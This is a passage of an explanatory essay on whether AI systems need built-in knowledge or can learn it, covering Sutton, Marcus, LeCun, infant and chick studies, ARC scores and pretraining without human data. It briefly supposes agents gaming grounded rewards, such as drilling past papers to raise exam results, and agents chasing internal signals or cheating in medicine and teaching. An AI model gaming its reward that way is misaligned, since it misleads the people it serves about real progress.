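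Silver and Sutton allow agents to start with some human knowledge. Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics, which began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated another hundred million by working with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton also suggest that a network could choose which measurements to reward for each user's goal, such as exam results for someone learning Spanish, and that the user's satisfaction could be used to correct the choice.

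This is the weakest part of the proposal. An agent could raise a student's exam results by drilling past papers rather than teaching the subject, and a student satisfied with the results might not notice. AlphaProof avoids this problem because its checker accepts only valid proofs. Silver and Sutton report no experiment showing that a grounded reward works as well for health or education.

Sutton repeated and sharpened these views in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he describes discovery as producing variation, evaluating it and keeping what works. He argues that ordinary generative models produce variation but can't evaluate the results, though he accepts that systems with an added test, such as AlphaProof or the programming tool Claude Code, can make real discoveries.

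In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his former student Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their criticism need not extend to data an agent generates by acting, because that experience includes the world's response, which purely synthetic text lacks. They also argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. If so, neither hand-built rules nor pretrained weights can be enough alone.

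In July 2026 the two founded Oak Lab to pursue this approach. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that they want an agent with a trillion parameters to learn and plan on 20 watts. In 2019 Brooks had cited 20 watts as the power consumption of a human brain, to show how wasteful machine learning was. Sutton now says that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. This is consistent with his essay, because he wants people to put their ingenuity into better ways of learning.

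### Marcus's list and LeCun's minimum

Gary Marcus, who had objected to calling AlphaZero a blank slate, thinks people should build in much more. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* lists ten candidates, including representations of objects, operations over variables, a distinction between kinds of things and individual things, causality, and a capacity to weigh costs against benefits. These are general tools for thinking, unlike the facts Lenat entered by hand in Cyc.

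Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, took the other side in a 2017 debate with Marcus at New York University. LeCun wanted as little innate machinery as possible and expected a system to learn most of what an infant knows about the physical world by watching and predicting what happens next. In a 2018 discussion at Stanford, the linguist Christopher Manning called built-in structure a necessary good, while LeCun called it a "necessary evil" because any assumption will be wrong for some data.

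LeCun accepted that a learner needs some structure, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. He and Marcus disagreed about how much, and both cited infants as evidence.

### What infants seem to know

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants start with a few specialised systems of knowledge. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core Knowledge*, describe four systems, which cover objects, goal-directed actions, number and the geometry of space, and suggest a fifth for social partners. These systems overlap heavily with what Sutton says people should not build into machines.

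Most of the evidence comes from how long infants look at events. In an experiment that Spelke and colleagues published in 1992, four-month-olds watched a ball fall behind a screen. When the screen went up, the ball was either on top of a shelf or underneath it, as if it had passed through. The infants looked longer when the ball was underneath. But in other tests they didn't seem surprised when an object stopped in mid-air. Infants apparently expect objects to be solid at an earlier age than they expect them to fall, which fits the idea that solidity has a special status.

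By four months, however, infants have watched objects for hundreds of hours. LeCun now has a more detailed account of how learning could explain such results, in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026). The paper places infants' surprise at impossible events alongside abilities that clearly depend on experience. For example, six-month-olds can tell monkey faces apart, but they lose this ability by nine months as they specialise in human faces.

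Experiments on animals can control experience much more strictly. In *Intuitive Physical Reasoning About Occluded Objects by Inexperienced Chicks*, Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) raised newly hatched chicks with an object that the chicks treated as a mother. When the object disappeared, the chicks searched behind a screen large enough to hide it rather than one that was too small. This is good evidence that chicks hatch with some knowledge of objects. It makes innate knowledge in human infants more plausible but doesn't establish it.

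### Evolution as a learned prior

If a chick hatches with knowledge of objects, its species acquired that knowledge through natural selection, a process of trial and error over a very large number of lives. Evidence of innate knowledge therefore supports Marcus's claim that an individual learner benefits from a rich starting point, but it doesn't show that people have to engineer that starting point.

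Evolution can pass on only so much detail. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this point in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). The human genome has about 3 billion positions with four possible letters each, so it holds at most

$$3\times10^9\times2=6\times10^9\text{ bits,}$$

or about 750 megabytes. A human brain has around $10^{14}$ connections, so the genome has less than one ten-thousandth of a bit for each. It can specify general wiring rules and a few precise circuits, but not most individual connections.

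A language model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 20 times as much space as the genome. Pretraining can therefore store far more detail than evolution can, including facts about particular people and places. This difference in size does not show which prior is better for learning something new.

### How much adults rely on familiar cues

Adults depend on priors from both evolution and experience, and this dependence is easy to overlook. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues built a simple platform game with ladders, keys and spikes. They also made versions with the same rules but different images, which hid or contradicted what players would expect. In one version, players could no longer tell what an object was for by looking at it.

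People finished the original game in about two minutes. When the researchers removed enough of the familiar cues, they took more than 20 minutes. General expectations were especially important, such as the expectation that things that look different from the background matter and that things that look alike behave alike. In another simple game, new images doubled the time people needed but made little difference to a reinforcement-learning agent, which had no such expectations.

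This is strong evidence that people learn new games quickly because of what they already know. But the participants were all adults, so the experiment can't separate what they had learned from what was innate. People have to learn that a key opens a door, though a tendency to notice objects might be innate.

### What ARC scores show

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) around Spelke's core knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task reveals little about a system's ability to learn unless you know what knowledge and practice it started with. His puzzles therefore assume only basic knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and geometry. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

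Hand-built knowledge did best at first. The winning program in a 2020 competition searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations and solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. General-purpose models have since overtaken this approach. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this Anthropic model scored 97.5% on the original type of puzzle.

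ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best model at launch scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the Standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way.

As far as is publicly known, nobody gave these models a hand-written module for objects or geometry, so their scores are good evidence that a system doesn't need one to solve such tasks. But the models had learned from vast amounts of human data, including many descriptions of objects, puzzles and games, so the scores don't show that a system can solve the tasks without prior knowledge. Developers may also have trained the models on similar tasks. Chollet wanted to compare how efficiently people and machines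 learn from the same starting point, but their starting points are still very different.

The engineering around the model also mattered. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference fits Brooks's view that human design has moved rather than disappeared, although managing context isn't the same as knowing about objects.

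### Pretraining without human data

A cleaner test would start with random weights and no human data. Cowsik and colleagues tried this with two transformers of the same design. The generator writes short programs, and the learner predicts each next byte, a number from 0 to 255, of the programs' output. Computers store text, images and sound as bytes, so researchers can test the learner on any of them without changing it.

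The programs use a minimal language with eight instructions, which move left or right along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, start or end a loop, and read or write a byte. The program `+[.++]` adds 1 to a cell, then repeatedly prints the number and adds 2, which produces 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The language is universal, meaning that it can express any computation given enough time and memory.

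In each round, the generator writes new programs. The researchers' software adds altered copies of programs that earned high rewards and repeats some older ones. The learner trains on all the output, and the generator gets a reward for each program.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict. But a program can be as hard as it likes by inserting random bytes, which contain nothing to learn. They needed a reward for output that was still unfamiliar but had a pattern the learner could pick up, so they compared each program with what the learner had recently been learning. If $y$ is a program's output and $L$ is the learner's loss, the reward is

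$$r=\left|\nabla L(y)\cdot P\,(\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta_{\text{now}})\right|.$$

The gradient $\nabla L(y)$ measures how much a small change to each weight would affect the loss on this output. The difference $\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta_{\text{now}}$ measures how the weights have moved since halfway through the training so far, and $P$ scales each weight by the size of its current training step.

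Consider a learner with two weights, and ignore $P$. Since the halfway point, the first weight has changed by 0.4 and the second hasn't changed. A program whose gradient is $(0.5,0)$ earns 0.2, because it involves the weight that has changed. A program with gradient $(0,0.5)$ earns nothing, and one that the learner has mastered earns almost nothing, because its gradient is close to zero. Random bytes should also earn little, because their effects on the weights have no consistent direction and tend to cancel out over time.

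### How well the learner did on real data

The learner improved steadily on web text, photographs, speech and melodies that it had never trained on. Cowsik and colleagues fitted the loss to

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the computing power used and $E$ is a floor that more self-play would not get below. For text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times the computing power removes about 25% of the loss above the floor. For melodies it removes 44%. For images it removes either 14% or 28%, depending on whether the file lists each pixel's three colours together or each colour separately.

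These rates are broadly similar to those for models that train on real data. That is a comparison of how fast the loss falls, not of how good the models are. Separate tests on models with a million parameters give a better idea of the level, and also show how much the choice of reward mattered. The scores are in bits per byte, where lower is better and a model that treats all bytes as equally likely scores 8:

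| Reward for the generator | Web text | Images | Melodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen reward | 5.34 | 5.96 | 2.20 |
| The same rewards, shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 3.26 |
| The actual fall in the learner's loss | 7.40 | 7.59 | 4.14 |
| None, with random programs instead | 7.75 | 7.83 | 7.09 |
| The chosen reward with its sign reversed | 10.62 | 10.59 | 11.00 |

The text score is still poor, since a code based only on how often each character occurs in English typically needs less than 5 bits per character. Rewarding the actual fall in loss did badly, even though it seems the most direct measure of progress, partly because some of those runs broke down.

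With shuffled rewards, each program receives another program's reward, so the generator can't learn which programs were useful. Yet this version kept about three quarters of the improvement over random programs on text and melodies, and more than a third on images. Much of the benefit on text and melodies may therefore come from other parts of the procedure, such as repeating and altering old programs. This resembles the puzzling finding that language models can improve with random rewards.

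There is better evidence that the generator learned something useful over time. Cowsik and colleagues trained new learners on programs from different stages of self-play, and those trained on programs from later stages predicted text, sound and images better. The generator also found programs for the Fibonacci sequence within 512 rounds, while a search through 164 million random programs found none.

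### A fixed preference and a hand-designed grammar

One comparison bears on whether the prior has to be engineered. When the learner trained on random programs from the same language, with shorter programs more likely, it improved much more slowly than with self-play. In theory, a preference for short programs is enough to make learning possible, but here the system also had to learn which short programs were worth running.

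The other comparison used random grammars, sets of rules for building sequences from nested parts, which people designed to resemble the structure of language. These grammars worked better than self-play on text and computer code, but self-play did much better on images, music and sound. The hand-designed prior was therefore better only where its assumptions fitted the data.

Self-play also produced a more flexible learner, which could work out from a series of examples how to reverse a string, look up a value in a list or add two numbers, without any change to its weights. Learners trained on random programs showed little of this ability. Those trained on grammars did well at looking up values but poorly at most of the other tasks.

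### What "zero data" still included

No human data entered the training sets, but people supplied a good deal of prior knowledge:

- The transformer architecture and the training method, including the task of predicting the next byte.
- A programming language in which every string of instructions runs. The generator can't write an invalid program, so the language does much of the work of Pu and colleagues' data gate.
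- Ten shortcuts for operations that people often use when they write in this language, such as clearing a cell. The random programs in the comparison could use them too.
- A preference for short programs. The generator starts close to it, and a penalty discourages it from moving far away. Under this preference, each extra instruction makes a program 19 times less likely.
- The reward, which the researchers chose after trying several at a small scale.
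- Settings such as the learning rate, which they tuned on web text and human DNA.

The tuning lets only a little information about real data into the system. A choice among a thousand combinations of settings carries at most 10 bits, which is far too few to teach a model English spelling. The information in the choice of language and reward is harder to measure, since researchers rely on experience when they decide what to try.

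Cowsik and colleagues accept that their method can't teach facts about the world. They distinguish universal structure, such as copying, nesting and counting, from contingent information, such as which city is the capital of France. Their formula for a model's loss gives each kind its own term, which shrinks as the model gets more of it:

$$\text{loss}=\text{floor}+\frac{c_1}{S^{p}}+\frac{c_2}{K^{q}}+\frac{c_3}{N^{r}}.$$

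Here $S$ is the amount of universal structure, $K$ is the amount of contingent information, $N$ is the size of the model, and the other letters are constants. Self-play can increase $S$ without limit, but it leaves the $K$ term unchanged. This is an interpretation of the results that the experiments didn't test, but the data-processing inequality also implies that self-play alone can't supply contingent information.

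The models all had fewer than 25 million parameters. The largest was also a useful starting point for ordinary training. It reduced the real data needed to finish training from 496 million to 320 million tokens on sound recordings, and from 588 million to 421 million on images. The difference in final loss was small, and these figures exclude the tokens used in self-play, which could number up to 34 billion. The method would make economic sense only if many later models could benefit from the same self-play or if real data were very scarce.

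### Programs that a language model evolves

In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) looked for a learned prior small enough to read. They compare it to DNA, a compact code that lets a wildebeest run soon after birth. Their system evolves a single Python program that generates training data. Claude Sonnet 4, a pretrained language model, rewrites the program, and a small transformer trains on the generated data and then on a real dataset. The system keeps the new version if the transformer does at least as well as it did with the best version so far. Each search tried ten programs.

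The main comparison was with a handwritten program that combined 28 kinds of pattern from earlier research, such as matching brackets, sorting and simple arithmetic. The search optimised programs for each of four collections of text and code. On the collection they were optimised for, the evolved programs led to a perplexity that was on average 0.21 lower than with the handwritten program. Models also did better on puzzles after training on the evolved programs. In Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes into place, they solved 8.6% of test problems, compared with 1.9% after training on the handwritten program.

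When Gu and colleagues tested the programs they had evolved for Wikipedia text on three other collections, the advantage mostly disappeared. The average lead over the handwritten program was 0.035, which chance could easily explain ($p=0.55$). The evolved programs were slightly ahead on two collections and behind on the third, where results varied greatly between runs. The search clearly found better priors for particular datasets, but there is no good evidence that it found a better general one.

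The system also didn't replace human knowledge. The handwritten program's 28 kinds of pattern still produced between 43% and 74% of the data in the final programs, and Claude had learned from human text and code. But Claude didn't need to see the task. When Gu and colleagues hid the target puzzles in one search, so that Claude saw only its programs and their scores, the final models solved 19.6% of the problems, compared with 21.6% when Claude could see examples. The scores apparently mattered more than Claude's knowledge of the puzzle, though the test covered only one puzzle and its results varied widely.

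Training on real data also removed most of the advantage. The evolved programs led the four other sources of synthetic data by 0.78 to 1.55 in perplexity after 2,000 steps, but by only 0.06 to 0.14 after 20,000. This is Sutton's pattern on a very small scale, in models with fewer than a million parameters, except that the prior here was learned rather than engineered.

### Evolution and development as a design

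Dupoux and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, propose a middle position that takes evolution seriously as an engineering method. They note that no animal starts with a randomly connected brain. Researchers give current AI systems a starting point too, by choosing their data, training stages and rewards. They argue that, in that sense, people do much of a model's learning for it.

Dupoux and colleagues propose an agent with three parts. System A learns by observing, and System B learns by acting. System M decides what the agent should attend to and when it should explore, plan or learn. They want System M to be hardwired, so the agent can't change it during its life. The hardwiring may not need to contain much. They describe infants' interest in faces, for example, as just a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. This preference contains almost no knowledge of faces, but it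 directs infants to data from which they can learn about faces.

People would not write System M themselves. A set of parameters $\phi$, which plays the part of a genome, would determine System M and the initial states $A_0$ and $B_0$. The agent then learns over its lifetime by

$$(A_{i+1},B_{i+1})=\text{Update}(M,A_i,B_i,\text{environment}),$$

and an outer process adjusts $\phi$ according to how well whole lifetimes turn out. People design only the environments and the measure of success.

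LeCun now accepts a fixed controller, but he wants an outer learning process to find it, so his position has changed less than it may seem. The proposal leaves people with two very important choices, since a bad measure of success would produce the wrong kind of agent. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that agents built this way might pursue internal signals that no longer match the intended goal, as animals do in addiction.

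The main obstacle is computing time, because the outer process gets only one result from each simulated lifetime. If a lifetime took an hour to simulate, a million would take a single computer 114 years. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint and think fully autonomous systems are probably decades away. The plan is coherent, but they have not built such a system, so the paper has no evidence that it works. PRECOCIAL has a similar but much smaller outer loop, with ten candidates per search.

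A reader's comment under Brooks's essay suggests a more modest compromise, in which built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, and training examples can supply whatever is too hard to state. Convolution mostly meets this standard, because an object is usually the same object wherever it appears in a picture. A rule that every round, orange thing is a fruit doesn't meet it, because the rule would exclude the correct label for a basketball.

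### What would count against each side

Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, so a system that does well because of it doesn't refute him. It would count against him if a hand-built component kept its advantage as data and computing power grew a thousandfold. Researchers could test this by training models of many sizes with and without the component. Cowsik and colleagues' grammars are a good candidate, because they still beat self-play on text at the largest scale tested.

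Brooks's claim that people always supply a lot of ingenuity is hard to refute unless someone measures that ingenuity, for example in hours of work per task. His more specific claim, that most problems need a person to design a particular network, has not held up well, because developers now use similar transformers for text, images and sound.

The best evidence against Marcus would be a system that had none of his ten mechanisms built in and acquired them from about as much experience as a child gets. Current language models don't provide it, because they train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. LeCun's original view would be weakened if learners that predict video still lacked a grasp of solid objects after years of the kind of input an infant sees, since that would suggest watching isn't enough. The chick experiments already count against the idea that every animal learns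 about objects by watching.

Silver and Sutton would be wrong about human data if a model trained only to imitate people, with no test of its output, kept discovering things nobody knew. Their optimism about experience would be less justified if agents with grounded rewards kept improving in mathematics and programming but stalled or cheated in medicine and teaching. The most immediate test of pretraining without human data, which Cowsik and colleagues identify themselves, is whether the improvement continues in larger models.
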